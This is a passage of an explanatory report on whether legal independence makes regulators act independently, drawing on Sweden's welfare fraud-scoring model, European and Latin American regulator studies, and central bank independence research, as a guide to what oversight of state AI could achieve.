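# What cross-country evidence on regulator independence predicts for AI oversight bodies

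## What is regulator independence, and what would real oversight of state AI be?

Regulator independence is the degree to which a public body that enforces rules can decide cases without pressure from politicians or from those it supervises. Economists first studied it in central banks. Political scientists then studied regulators of telecoms, energy, finance and data protection, and asked why some act independently while others with similar laws do not. Governments are now creating bodies to oversee artificial intelligence, and part of their job will be to oversee the state's own use of it. State-deployed AI is AI that a public body uses in its own decisions or operations, for example to check welfare claims, support policing or control a border.

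### A fraud score in Sweden

In 2013, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan), which runs the country's social security, introduced a machine-learning system to give benefit applicants risk scores. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. One model covered the temporary parental allowance, which pays parents who stay home with a sick child. Investigations delayed payments, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that recipients did not know an algorithm had flagged them.

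People inside the Swedish state objected for years. In 2018 the inspectorate for social insurance, ISF, concluded that the parental-allowance model did not treat applicants equally. The agency using the model rejected the analysis and kept using it. According to Amnesty International, the agency's own data protection officer warned in 2020 that it had no legal basis for profiling people.

The agency also refused nearly every information request that journalists sent it over three years, but the inspectorate released a dataset to them that the agency had withheld. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes the dataset, which covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and a random draw the other 1,047. The random draw gives a baseline for how often each group makes mistakes. Women made no more mistakes than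 men, yet the model selected them more than 1.5 times as often. Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Swedish one. But the model's flags were also right 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish one. Statisticians have shown that such measures of fairness often can't all hold at once, so a regulator would have had a real question to rule on.

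No regulator did. IMY, Sweden's data protection authority (the regulator that enforces privacy law against companies and, in most countries, public bodies), opened an inquiry in June 2025, seven months after the journalists published. The agency replied in September that it had taken the model out of use a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's two-page decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), closed the file in November because the processing IMY meant to examine had ceased. The decision did not settle whether the scoring had ever been lawful.

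The agency could have stopped the system, and eventually did. The inspectorate could only publish a critical report, and the data protection officer could only write a warning. A court could have ruled if someone had sued, but people rarely sue over an algorithm they have never heard of. The data protection authority was the outside body with the power to demand the data and ban the processing, but it only became involved twelve years after the system was introduced.

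### What independence means

A regulatory agency is a public body that has legal powers over a sector or activity and is not under a minister's direct command. The data protection authority fits that definition, and the Social Insurance Agency is the body it supervises here.

*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) distinguishes between an agency's formal and actual independence. Formal independence is the protection from political control written into the agency's laws. These laws set how long the head serves, who can dismiss the head and on what grounds, whether a minister can overturn a decision, and who controls the budget and staff. Actual independence is the degree to which the agency decides without political interference in practice. This is a strict standard, because interference includes not only threats and inducements but also the agency's own regard for what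 politicians would prefer. A head who drops a case because the minister would hate it has lost some independence, even if nobody asked for the case to be dropped.

An agency can be more or less independent in practice than its statute suggests. Drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers that they expect ministers to use only in an emergency, so agencies there can have more freedom in practice than in law. The Portuguese government needed no change in the law when it declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, the chair of the competition authority, after he had clashed with ministers over tough action against former state-owned utilities. Researchers can assess formal independence by reading the statute, but they have to infer actual independence from evidence such as how long agency heads stay in post.

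### Independence from whom

Regulators can come under pressure from both politicians and the industry they regulate. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, look for different signs of each. Partisan appointments and political influence on the budget point to dependence on politicians. Officials who move back and forth between the agency and the companies it supervises point to dependence on industry. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that an agency that politicians control closely should be fairly free of the industry, because it can't serve both.

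That offers little comfort when the supervised body is a ministry or a welfare agency, because both masters are then the state.

EU privacy law required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence", and Germany argued in court that this meant independence only from the bodies they supervised. It described state scrutiny of the authorities as merely the administration checking itself. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed. It held that a government may have its own interest in how others handle personal data, for example because it has contracts with the company concerned or wants the database for taxation or law enforcement. The Court found that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach the rule, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to suit whoever scrutinises them, which it called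 "prior compliance". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions and had joined the case, concluded in EDPS (2010) that such an authority must not be part of government.

The case was about authorities that supervised private companies. Those that supervised German public bodies already formally answered only to their parliaments. Schütz (2012), in *The Set Up of Data Protection Authorities as a New Regulatory Approach*, doubted that they were independent in practice. The federal commissioner's office was organisationally part of the Interior Ministry, which had a say over its staff, and many of those staff expected to return to the ministry. The same ministry ran national security policy, which often involved the government's most intrusive use of personal data.

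Germany's better argument was that democracy requires officials who can intervene in people's lives to answer to a minister, who answers to parliament. An authority outside that line is not accountable to voters. The Court replied that parliament keeps plenty of influence because it can appoint the authority's head, define its powers and demand reports, and that judges can review every decision. I don't think this settles the objection, though, since an authority that overrules an elected government on welfare fraud will face it again.

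### Why governments give power away

Researchers have asked why politicians give up power to a body they can't command. One answer is that doing so makes their promises believable. A government may sincerely want low inflation for the next decade and still gain from cutting interest rates a few months before an election. Firms and unions know this, so they set prices and wages on the assumption that the government will break its promise, and the country gets inflation anyway. Giving a central bank control of interest rates removes the temptation. Telecoms companies face a similar problem. A company that lays cable in a market where a state monopoly used to operate can't dig it up again if the government later changes the rules against it, so it wants a regulator independent of the government before it invests. Consistent with this, Gilardi and Maggetti report that utility regulators have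 significantly more formal independence than regulators of food safety, medicines and the environment, where governments have less need to attract investors.

Expertise is another reason for independence. Central banks need specialists to set interest rates, telecom regulators need them to price network access, and data protection authorities need them to audit software. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because a ministry can hire specialists too.

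Data protection authorities have a further purpose: to check the state that created them. Schütz thinks this sets them apart from most other regulators and gives the state more reason than usual to try to influence what they do.

This difference in purpose suggests that governments will tolerate an independent central bank more readily than an independent overseer of their own AI. A government that commits to leaving inflation or telephone markets to an independent body can hope for cheaper borrowing or more investment, and investors tend to notice when it breaks that commitment. When an overseer bans a government's welfare model, the government loses a tool. The people who benefit from the ban are scattered, and many never learn that the model existed.

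Governments also have less noble reasons to create independent regulators. Ministers can blame them for unpopular decisions, and governments copy one another. Gilardi found that a country became more likely to set up an independent regulator as the number of such regulators in other countries and sectors grew. A government that creates an agency because others have one may not have thought much about having to accept its decisions.

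### From statute to outcome

The usual case for independent agencies is that they lead to better policy. Hanretty and Koop point out that for this to be true, the statute has to change how the agency behaves, that behaviour has to change its decisions, and those decisions have to change outcomes.

Any link can fail. An agency with a strong statute may still defer to ministers. An agency that does act independently may lack the staff to bring a case, and one that is both independent and active may still get things wrong. Britain's Financial Services Authority had independence in law and in practice, more than 2,500 employees and wide powers, but it failed to prevent the financial crisis of 2008, and the government then decided to break it up.

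Research is thinnest on how independence affects regulators' performance. Central banks are the exception, because inflation can be measured and most people agree that it should be low. Other regulators have vaguer and more mixed goals, and Gilardi and Maggetti considered the question largely unanswered for them. AI oversight also lacks a measure like inflation, but outsiders can often observe whether an overseer acted and whether the public body complied.

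### Real oversight in four steps

Real oversight of a state AI system takes four steps.

1. Learn: the overseer finds out that a public body uses the system, whether from a register, a complaint, a tip or the press.
2. Inspect: it examines the data, the documents and, where necessary, the model, without having to rely on the public body's own description.
3. Decide: it issues a binding decision, such as an order to change or stop the system.
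4. Be obeyed: the public body does what the decision requires, if need be after losing in court.

The Swedish fraud score passed the first step and reached the second. The data protection authority, which had the power to enforce its conclusions, asked written questions and was told that the model was gone. The inspectorate had investigated much more thoroughly in 2018, using data on thousands of cases, but the agency could dismiss its conclusions.

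The system did stop, and a regulator that gets results with a letter may be doing well. The test leaves out this kind of quiet influence, so it will sometimes underrate an authority that people fear. But a withdrawal without a ruling leaves open whether another agency may use a similar model, or whether the same agency may bring its own back. *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (Lund, 2026) reported that, a year later, the Swedish authority had opened an inquiry into another agency, the public employment service, whose caseworkers use a statistical tool to judge whether a jobseeker should join a support programme. Tips and media reports prompted the inquiry. The authority planned an on-site inspection for the end of November 2026, and also wants to know whether the tool makes decisions automatically.

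Independence most directly affects an authority's decisions. To learn about state AI systems and inspect them, the authority also needs money, staff and access. Whether the government obeys it depends on the courts and on the government's own habits. A fully independent authority can therefore still fail to provide real oversight.

### Comparing countries

Most of the evidence compares countries, often grouped by income. Each July, the World Bank sorts economies into four groups by national income per person in the previous calendar year. For the year to June 2027, Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists lower-middle income as $1,176 to $4,635, upper-middle income as $4,636 to $14,375, and high income as anything above that. In this report, "rich" means high-income, and "middle-income" means lower-middle and upper-middle income.

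These labels measure only income. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Jordan rose to upper-middle income after its statisticians found that its economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%. Neither revision changed the country's regulators. Countries also move between groups over time, so a country that a 1990s study counts as poor may now be comfortably middle-income.

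A correlation across countries means that two things tend to occur together. A causal effect is what would happen to one if somebody changed the other. Suppose that agencies with strong legal protection also resist ministers more. The law may be the cause, but governments that respect courts probably respect regulators too, and may also be more willing to write strong protections. In that case the habit of respecting law produces both the protections and the resistance, and a country that copied the statute without the habit would gain little.

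Hidden factors can also make a law look less effective than it is. One example is the number of veto players, which are actors, such as a coalition party or a second chamber, whose consent a government needs to change policy. Gilardi found more formal independence in countries with few veto players, while Maggetti's work links having several to greater actual independence. A simple comparison therefore tends to be between agencies with strong legal protection in countries with few veto players and agencies with weak protection in countries with several. Even if the legal protection works, the two groups may appear about equally independent in practice.

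Researchers get closer to a reform's causal effect when they compare the change in a country that reformed with the change in similar countries that did not. This comparison can still mislead if governments pass reforms just when they have already decided to behave differently. A reform that an outside court forces on a government is better evidence, because the government did not choose the timing.

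The Swedish withdrawal poses the same problem on a small scale. The inquiry opened in June 2025 and the model was withdrawn by about the start of August, which suggests that the inquiry caused the withdrawal. But the agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped so it could check the model against the EU's new AI Act, and that it had no plans to restart because employers were now sending it data on absences. Bad press may also have contributed. Separating these possible causes would require a similar agency that had the same press and the same new law but no inquiry.

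## Does a law granting independence make a regulator act independently?

To test whether the law matters, researchers have to score each agency on how well its statute protects its independence and on how independent it is in practice. They disagree about how to produce both scores, and this explains some of the dispute over the law's effect.

### Scoring a statute

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored the laws behind 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries on an index from 0 to 1. The regulators covered seven sectors, from telecoms to food safety. The index is the average of five parts:

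- the status of the agency's head
- the status of its board
- its relationship with government and parliament
- its finances and organisation
- its regulatory powers

The part on the agency's head has six questions. Suppose a minister appoints the head (0 points) for five years (0.60), can dismiss the head only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67) and can renew the appointment once (0.50). The head may not hold another government post (1.00), and the law does not require candidates to be independent (0). The average is 0.46, which adds 0.09 to the agency's total. If parliament appointed the head instead, the total would rise by less than 0.02.

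About a fifth of Gilardi's cases score 0 because a ministry still regulated the sector directly. No agency scores above 0.83.

The part on regulatory powers has only one question, whether the agency shares its powers with anyone. That question counts as much as all six about the agency's head combined. Gilardi weighted the five parts equally because nobody knew how much each contributed.

In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012), Hanretty and Koop objected that powers and independence differ, since an agency can use narrow powers freely or broad powers under orders. They also objected to treating a gap in the law as permission. A statute with no rule on whether the agency's head may hold government office gets the same score as one that allows it, although the drafters may have thought a ban too obvious to write down. The index also gives more points for appointment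 by parliament than by the government, even though a government with a majority controls both kinds of appointment.

They instead estimated the weights from data. They surveyed 502 regulators worldwide, used 175 replies, and analysed the answers with a method from educational testing. A good exam question is one that strong students tend to get right and weak students tend to get wrong. A question that both groups answer equally well doesn't help measure ability. Here the agencies are the students, the legal provisions are the questions, and formal independence is the ability. Formal independence is a "latent trait", meaning researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from the pattern of answers.

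In the model, an agency's underlying response to a question is α + βθ plus random error. Here θ is the agency's formal independence, α sets how readily agencies reach the more protective answers, and β is how sharply the question separates strongly protected agencies from weakly protected ones. The agency's answer moves up to the next more protective category for each threshold the response passes. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so going from a five-year term to a six-year term can be a bigger step than going from four years to five.

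Hanretty and Koop dropped four questions whose β was near zero or negative: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the agency must report to parliament, and whether it has sole competence in its field. The question about sole competence made up a fifth of Gilardi's index but turned out to measure something other than independence.

The retained questions include whether the head may hold another public post (weight 1.52), whether board members can be reappointed (1.35), and whether the head serves a fixed term (1.16). The rules on dismissing the head (0.58), control of the agency's budget (0.16), and the source of its funding (0.13) have lower weights.

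Funding may still matter to an agency's independence despite its low weight, because the weights measure how well a provision predicts the rest of the statute, not how well it protects the agency. With a weight of 0.13, who pays for an agency barely predicts its other legal protections. A minister who can halve an agency's budget may still have strong influence over it even if its head can't be dismissed. Hanretty and Koop think appointments may also affect actual independence, even though they don't fit the formal measure.

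Anyone scoring a statute should therefore base the score mainly on the terms on which the head and board serve, and separately record who appoints them and who provides the funding. Gaps in the law should count as missing information, because statutes with no rule on dismissal can be more protective overall than statutes with an explicit but weak one. According to Hanretty and Koop, a researcher with time for only one question should ask how long board members serve.

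These choices can change a study's conclusions. Gilardi found that formal independence rises with the risk that a government will lose office to rivals, but falls again where parties alternate so often that they expect to return to power soon. When Hanretty and Koop reran the analysis with their own scores, the fall disappeared. Their weights may not suit statutes in developing countries, however, because regulators in richer countries were more likely to answer the survey.

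### Measuring independence in practice

Most large studies measure actual independence by when agency heads leave. They usually use two measures that economists devised for central banks. The turnover rate is one divided by the average tenure, in years, of an agency's heads. Political vulnerability is the share of government changes followed within six months by a new agency head.

An agency with four heads in 12 years has an average tenure of three years and a turnover rate of 0.33 per year. The mean in Hanretty and Koop's Western European sample is 0.19, or a little over five years per head. If the government also changed four times in those 12 years, and a new agency head followed one of those changes within six months, the agency's political vulnerability is 25%, compared with a sample mean of 9%.

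Hanretty and Koop put both measures on a common scale, averaged them, and subtracted the result from 1, so that a higher score means more independence. The average agency scores 1, and the agency in the example scores about −0.2. The actual scores run from −2.03 to 1.88.

Both measures are crude. Heads also leave because they retire or find a better job, and a term may happen to end just after an election. Where governments rarely change, the political vulnerability measure can stay at zero whatever ministers do. It also doesn't reflect how drastic a change was. The Greek financial markets regulator got a new head after only one of five changes of government, but that time, in 2004, the incoming government replaced the entire board.

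The biggest worry is that a head who always defers to ministers may last for decades. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 heads in their data who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen had led agencies where a change of government had never brought a new head, which Hanretty and Koop took as a sign that these heads were not subservient. This is weak evidence, because a head who pleased every government would also survive every change. The heads' biographies are more convincing. For example, Valfrid Paulsson, the first head of Sweden's environmental protection agency, successfully opposed the government's plan to dam a river and later served under governments of the opposing side.

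Measures of departures capture quiet interference as well as sackings. Ministers rarely dismiss the head of a regulator outright. Some heads resign under pressure, as Svein Aasmundstad of Norway's financial regulator did in 1992 after a dispute with the board and the finance ministry. By far the most common method is not to reappoint the head, as happened to Abel Mateus in Portugal. But no measure of departures can detect a case that an agency dropped to avoid trouble. *A social network-based approach to assess de facto independence of regulatory agencies* (2013) instead maps a regulator's relationships with politicians, companies and other regulators. This requires detailed work on each agency, while departure dates are easy to look up.

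### Eighty-seven agencies in Western Europe

Hanretty and Koop collected the tenures of 321 heads of 87 agencies in 17 countries and asked what predicted actual independence. Besides formal independence, they included the rule of law, measured by a World Bank index, and the number of veto players. They expected both to protect an agency. With more veto players, for example, a minister who wants to punish the agency needs more people to agree.

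All three factors mattered. Multiplying each coefficient by its factor's standard deviation, which measures how much the factor varies across the sample, makes the coefficients comparable.

| Factor | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Change in actual independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | 1.400 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Formal independence | 1.118 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Veto players | 0.171 | 1.40 | 0.24 |

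A typical step up in legal protection goes with a rise in actual independence of about three-tenths of a standard deviation (one standard deviation is 0.82). Political vulnerability falls from the average of 9% to about 5%, and the average head stays about eight months longer, although the evidence on tenure is weaker. A typical step up in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, has more than twice the effect of a step up in legal protection.

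Hanretty and Koop also expected politicians to interfere more in areas they care about. They found no sign of this, but their only measure of how much politicians care about an area was the political importance of the ministry linked to each agency.

A stronger statute alone would not close the gap between the Greek financial markets regulator and its German counterpart, BaFin. The gap is almost 2.25 points, and going from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest adds only about 1.1. Hanretty and Koop calculate that for its regulator to overtake BaFin, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator the third-highest formal independence in the sample. A parliament can make only the second of these changes by passing a law, which can take a few months.

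The result depends on taking the other factors into account. Without them, the correlation between formal and actual independence is almost zero (0.03). Hanretty and Koop report this figure in a note and don't explain it. The most likely explanation is that strong statutes are more common in countries where other conditions make regulators less independent.

Gilardi's finding on veto players fits this, and the rule of law seems to follow the same pattern. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, the median regulator's formal independence score is below 0.3 in Germany and Austria and above 0.6 in Ireland and Italy, and Italy has a much weaker rule of law than Germany. If two agencies' formal scores differ by 0.3, the coefficient predicts a gap in actual independence of about 0.34. But if the agency with the weaker law is in a country that scores 0.24 higher on the rule of law, which is well under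 one standard deviation, the predicted gap disappears. Across the whole sample, correlations of about −0.3 between formal independence and each of the other two factors would be roughly enough to hide the law's effect.

The claim about veto players is less certain. Gilardi's sample includes the ministries that score 0 for independence. In one of his three models, veto players affected whether a country had an agency at all, but not how much independence the agency got.

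The evidence that the law matters therefore depends on having adjusted for the right things, and it comes from only 17 countries. The finding also weakened somewhat when Hanretty and Koop counted new agency heads within nine or 12 months of a change of government, instead of six. Chance alone could then have produced such a strong link between formal and actual independence slightly more than one time in ten. They also compared different agencies with each other, not the same agency before and after a reform, so a reform may have less effect than the coefficient implies.

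### Sixteen regulators with a different answer

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Maggetti studied only 16 regulators but measured their independence in more detail, including how often officials met politicians, whether appointments were partisan and who influenced the budget.

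Some agencies clearly have more or less independence in practice than their statutes grant. BaFin and the Swedish competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper. The Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecom regulator had strong legal independence but much less in practice.

These cases show that a strong law is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence, but a law can still make independence more likely. Among the 16 regulators, those with stronger laws were slightly more independent on average. The estimated slope is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.5 and 1.3, a range that includes both no effect and a very large one.

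The correlation in Maggetti's data is 0.23, or 0.34 if statutes are scored using Hanretty and Koop's method. Oddly, the unadjusted link is stronger here than among the 87 agencies. With only 16 cases, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. Maggetti's study is good evidence that a statute is a poor guide to how independently any particular agency acts, but it only weakly supports the claim that statutes make no difference.

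Both studies found that veto players help regulators act independently. Maggetti found that older agencies tend to be more independent, but Hanretty and Koop found no such pattern. Maggetti also found that regulators active in European networks were more independent of the companies they regulate, perhaps because colleagues abroad give them information and allies.

### Fixed terms in Latin America

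Western European governments mostly obey their own laws, so these studies provide little evidence about countries where governments often don't. In *Delegation, presidential regimes, and Latin American regulatory agencies*, Jordana and Ramió (2010) examined how long the heads of telecom and financial regulators stayed in office. Latin American governments had created or reformed many such agencies in the 1990s. Almost all of the laws included protections such as fixed terms, but agency heads systematically resigned early.

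This is a problem for any index of formal independence. A fixed term is one of the provisions that best identifies a strong statute, but in these cases it often failed to keep the head in office. Heads could legally resign, so no president had to break the law.

The frequency of early departures varied. Agencies had somewhat less independence in practice where the president had stronger powers over legislation, which fits the European finding on veto players. Agencies with stronger organisations were better protected from patronage, or giving jobs to political supporters. Telecom regulators did worse than financial ones. Their legal protections were slightly weaker, although the theory that governments create independent regulators to reassure investors predicts that they would be well protected. *Agencies' formal independence and credible commitment in the Latin American regulatory state*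 (Pavon Mediano, 2020) also found evidence against a central claim of that theory in the statutes of 104 regulators in eight countries.

Hanretty and Koop note that Latin American regulators are on average less independent than Western European ones, and that this is consistent with the region's weaker rule of law. That reading is reasonable, but their model used no Latin American data. Western Europe has also had problems since its regulators gained their legal protections. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes how national politicians there have politicised agencies after giving them power.

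### Does independence let agencies slack?

Even if the law does make a regulator act independently, more independence may not be a good thing. Officials whom no minister can control may skip necessary work, investigate complaints superficially or spend money badly. The usual remedy is accountability, meaning a duty to give politicians information about decisions and explain them afterwards. A regulator can in principle be both independent and accountable, because it can explain a decision to parliament without having needed permission to make it.

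*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* tests this objection on competition authorities in 30 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 2005 to 2014. It scores each authority's statute separately for independence and for accountability, which includes duties such as sending annual plans, budgets and reports to government or parliament. The two scores are almost unrelated (correlation −0.16), so authorities with strong independence don't generally have weak accountability.

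The study measures quality by the star ratings that a trade publication, the *Global Competition Review*, gives authorities each year. The ratings combine the editors' judgement with a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists. Only about one in seven of the experts invited to take part in the survey responds. The ratings cover how well an authority works, for example whether its economic analysis is sound, but not whether markets become more competitive.

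The ratings also partly measure independence itself, because the editors reward authorities for pursuing politically sensitive cases, including ones against former state monopolies and government-sponsored distortions. Some link between independence and the ratings is therefore built in. However, a body that oversees ministries would need this willingness to pursue sensitive cases.

More independent authorities get better ratings, the opposite of what we would expect if independence led to slacking. An authority that is average in every respect has a 20% chance of earning at least four stars out of five. That chance rises to just over 40% if its independence is in the top fifth of the sample, and falls to 11.6% if its accountability is in the top fifth instead.

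The finding on accountability is less robust. It loses statistical significance when the study uses simple scores instead of the latent trait, or measures staff relative to the size of the economy. There is also no clear evidence that independence works better when accountability is high. The disappointing result may arise because annual plans and reports take up staff time, or because officials who expect questions from politicians start to anticipate what those politicians want. Governments may also impose more reporting on authorities that are already doing badly, but the study tested for this and found no sign of it.

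The study measured routine reporting to politicians and did not compare it with scrutiny by courts or the public, so its findings don't apply to accountability in general. Reporting may also be worth having for democratic control, as the Court of Justice thought, even if it doesn't improve a regulator's work.

Staffing is associated with better ratings, and so are the basic powers to open investigations, impose fines, make general rules and set the authority's own procedures. Moving an average authority into the top fifth for powers has a similar effect to moving it into the top fifth for independence.

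Adding 100 staff to an average authority has a smaller effect than either, but the model assumes that each extra person matters more in a small authority, and half of the yearly observations come from authorities with fewer than 100 people. Austria's authority, for example, had 17 competition staff in 2004. According to the model's coefficients, adding another 100 would have had as large an effect as raising its independence score by more than two points. Very few authorities could gain that much from a better statute, since most scores lie between about −1.5 and 1.7.

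The quality of the wider civil service also matters, and it can outweigh the statute. Germany's Federal Cartel Office has one of the weaker statutes in the sample, with an independence score of −1.44, but its rating rose from four stars to five. Mexico's authority had the highest score, 2.17, after a 2013 reform, but its rating stayed at three stars. The Greek authority's independence score rose from 0.08 to 1.25 in 2012, and by 2014 its rating had risen from 2.5 stars to 3.5. That fits the study's main finding, but a debt crisis was changing much of Greece's public administration at the same time.

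## Where has central bank independence worked?

Central banks offer a more reliable test than competition authorities of whether independence improves results. Researchers can compare decades of inflation figures from dozens of countries, while the star ratings of competition authorities depend partly on the opinions of editors and lawyers.

### The promise-keeping problem

Surprise inflation briefly benefits a government. Workers agree their wages expecting a certain rate of inflation. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper for firms in real terms, and they hire more people.

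In 1983 the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon modeled this temptation. In a simple version, the government tries to minimize ½π² − b(π − πᵉ). Here π is inflation in percent, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and b is how much the government values the jobs that surprise inflation creates.

Suppose b is 5 and the government promises zero inflation. If people believe the promise, keeping it gives a score of 0, but creating 5% inflation gives −12.5, which is better. People can foresee this, so they expect 5%. The government then scores 12.5 if it creates 5% inflation. It scores 25 if it keeps its promise, because wages have risen faster than prices and firms cut jobs. It therefore chooses 5%, and the country gets inflation without extra jobs.

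Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 solution was to give the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. In the example, a banker who gives the harm from inflation five times as much weight as the government does would choose 1% inflation, and people would expect that.

Central bank independence only works if the government can't easily overrule the banker. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) begins with a children's story in which Frog puts cookies on a high shelf so that he and Toad will stop eating them, and Toad points out that they can climb the ladder. Similarly, a parliament can repeal a central bank law, and a president can appoint an ally as governor or pressure the current one.

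The theory also predicts that independence won't reduce employment on average, because inflation that everyone expects doesn't create jobs. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, found a pattern like this in 16 OECD countries. Inflation was higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank, but they found little evidence that political control affected growth or unemployment.

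The economist Benjamin Friedman has pointed out that countries with more independent central banks tend to lose more output when they reduce inflation. They should lose less if independence works by making people believe the central bank's promises. Independence may therefore work for some other reason, or something else may produce both independence and low inflation.

The theory may also be a poor guide to very high inflation. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues, 2008) argues that such inflation in poorer countries usually happens because a government can't pay for its spending through taxes and borrowing. A law that stops the central bank from lending to the government could still help, but the government would have a much stronger reason to get around it.

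### Laws in rich countries, governors in poorer ones

Cukierman and colleagues extended the comparison to 72 countries, 21 rich and 51 developing, from 1950 to 1989. They scored each central bank's law from 0 to 1 on 16 criteria. Half of the total score depends on limits on lending to the government. The rest covers the governor's terms of office, who sets monetary policy, and whether the law makes stable prices the bank's main objective.

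Rich and developing countries had very similar central bank laws, with median legal independence scores of 0.33 and 0.34 in the 1980s. But developing countries tended to replace their governors more often. Over the four decades, more than half of them averaged more than one new governor every five years (a turnover rate above 0.20), while no rich country did. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. The country's turnover rate was 0.93, or a new governor about every 13 months.

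Cukierman and colleagues then tested whether formal independence and turnover predicted inflation. To keep a few hyperinflations from dominating the results, they divided inflation by one plus inflation, so 100% inflation counts as 0.5 and 10% as 0.09. The table gives their coefficients. A t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 means chance is an unlikely explanation.

| | Rich countries | Developing countries |
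|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | −0.06 (t = −2.5) | 0.01 (t = 0.1) |
| Turnover rate | −0.08 (t = −1.8) | 0.28 (t = 4.8) |

In rich countries, inflation is about three percentage points lower under a central bank law like West Germany's (which scores 0.69 for legal independence) than under one like Norway's (0.17). In developing countries, the law makes no visible difference to inflation, but if governors last two years instead of five, predicted inflation rises from, say, 11% to about 23%.

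In rich countries, almost all of central bank law's apparent effect on inflation comes from limits on lending to the government. The rules on the governor, on who sets policy and on the bank's objectives have no significant additional effect. So rules on agency heads' terms, which Hanretty and Koop found to be among the best signs of a strong statute, may not be what lowers inflation.

In developing countries, the legal length of a governor's term had little to do with how long governors actually stayed, much as with the heads of Latin American telecom and financial regulators. Cukierman and colleagues found that the law still did not matter in developing countries where governors stayed at least four years.

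Governor turnover can be a misleading measure of independence here too. Iceland had the lowest turnover in the sample and the highest inflation of any rich country, probably because its governors did what the government wanted. Japan changed governors more often than most rich countries but had low inflation, because its finance ministry, which strongly influenced the bank, was unusually opposed to inflation.

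Experts' answers to a questionnaire about how central banks worked in practice predicted inflation well in 22 countries. However, one question was how much priority the bank really gave to stable prices, and experts who knew the inflation figures would have found it hard to ignore them when answering.

The developing group also included Greece, Israel, Singapore and South Korea, which have since moved into the group where the law seemed to matter.

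### Fifty-two countries before and after reform

Acemoglu and colleagues looked at how inflation changed within each country when it reformed its central bank law, relative to changes elsewhere in the same years. Their sample covered 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, 40 of which made their central banks more independent, mostly in the 1990s. They left out Africa, where most reforms fell short of real independence, and the former socialist countries, many of which were reforming the rest of their economies at the same time.

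They expected reform to work best where the political system limited politicians to a moderate degree. Their model has a politician, the public and a lobby that profits from inflation, for example because it gets cheap government credit. The lobby pays the politician to allow inflation. Equilibrium inflation is

π = (1/β) × [α − (λη + ρ)/(1 − λ)], or zero if that is negative.

In this formula, λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the political system makes the politician care about the public. How much inflation the lobby wants depends on α and β, and the harm to the public depends on η. The extra penalty that reform imposes on a politician who allows inflation is ρ.

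With α = 10, β = 1 and η = 10, consider a reform that raises ρ from 0 to 2. If nothing constrains the politician (λ = 0), inflation falls only from 10 to 8, because the lobby pays a little more. At λ = 0.4, it falls from 3.3 to zero. At λ = 0.5 or above, the reform has no effect because inflation is already zero.

A 1995 law gave Zimbabwe's central bank its own budget and made controlling inflation its only objective, but President Robert Mugabe later resorted to hyperinflation when he had no other money left to reward the army and other key supporters. Britain, by contrast, already had low inflation before the Bank of England became independent in 1998.

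Acemoglu and colleagues measured λ using the 1-to-7 score for legal limits on arbitrary power in Polity IV, a political science dataset. They averaged each country's score over 1972 to 2004 and classed its constraints as intermediate if that average was within one standard deviation of the mean. Eight countries had weak constraints, including China and Indonesia; 25 had intermediate ones, including Argentina, India and France; and 19 had strong ones, including Germany and the United States.

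The estimates below cover the 40 reformers and use the same transformed inflation rate as the earlier study. The long-run estimates also allow for delayed effects and for inflation's tendency to persist.

| Constraints on the executive | Simple estimate (standard error) | Long-run estimate (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.000 (0.017) | −0.097 (0.13) |
| Intermediate | −0.097 (0.041) | −0.196 (0.01) |
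| Strong | −0.004 (0.021) | −0.060 (0.17) |

The simple estimate for the middle group is a fall of 24 percentage points at the sample's mean inflation of 58%. At the median of 8%, it is a fall of 11 points, which would turn inflation into deflation. The coefficient therefore mostly reflects countries with very high inflation and is a poor guide to what an ordinary country could expect.

The gap between the middle group and the countries with strong constraints is fairly reliable, but the gap between the middle and weak groups disappears in some versions of the analysis. When Acemoglu and colleagues sorted countries by the rule of law instead, the long-run effect was slightly larger in the weak group than in the middle one.

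### Is the middle group real?

Two economists published comments with the study, and both had serious doubts. Alberto Alesina, who worked on the earlier 16-country study, reran the analysis and found that the main results for the full sample became statistically insignificant when he left out only Argentina. He also objected that the weak group was too small. When he moved the boundary to make it larger, the effect of reform shifted from the middle group to the weak group.

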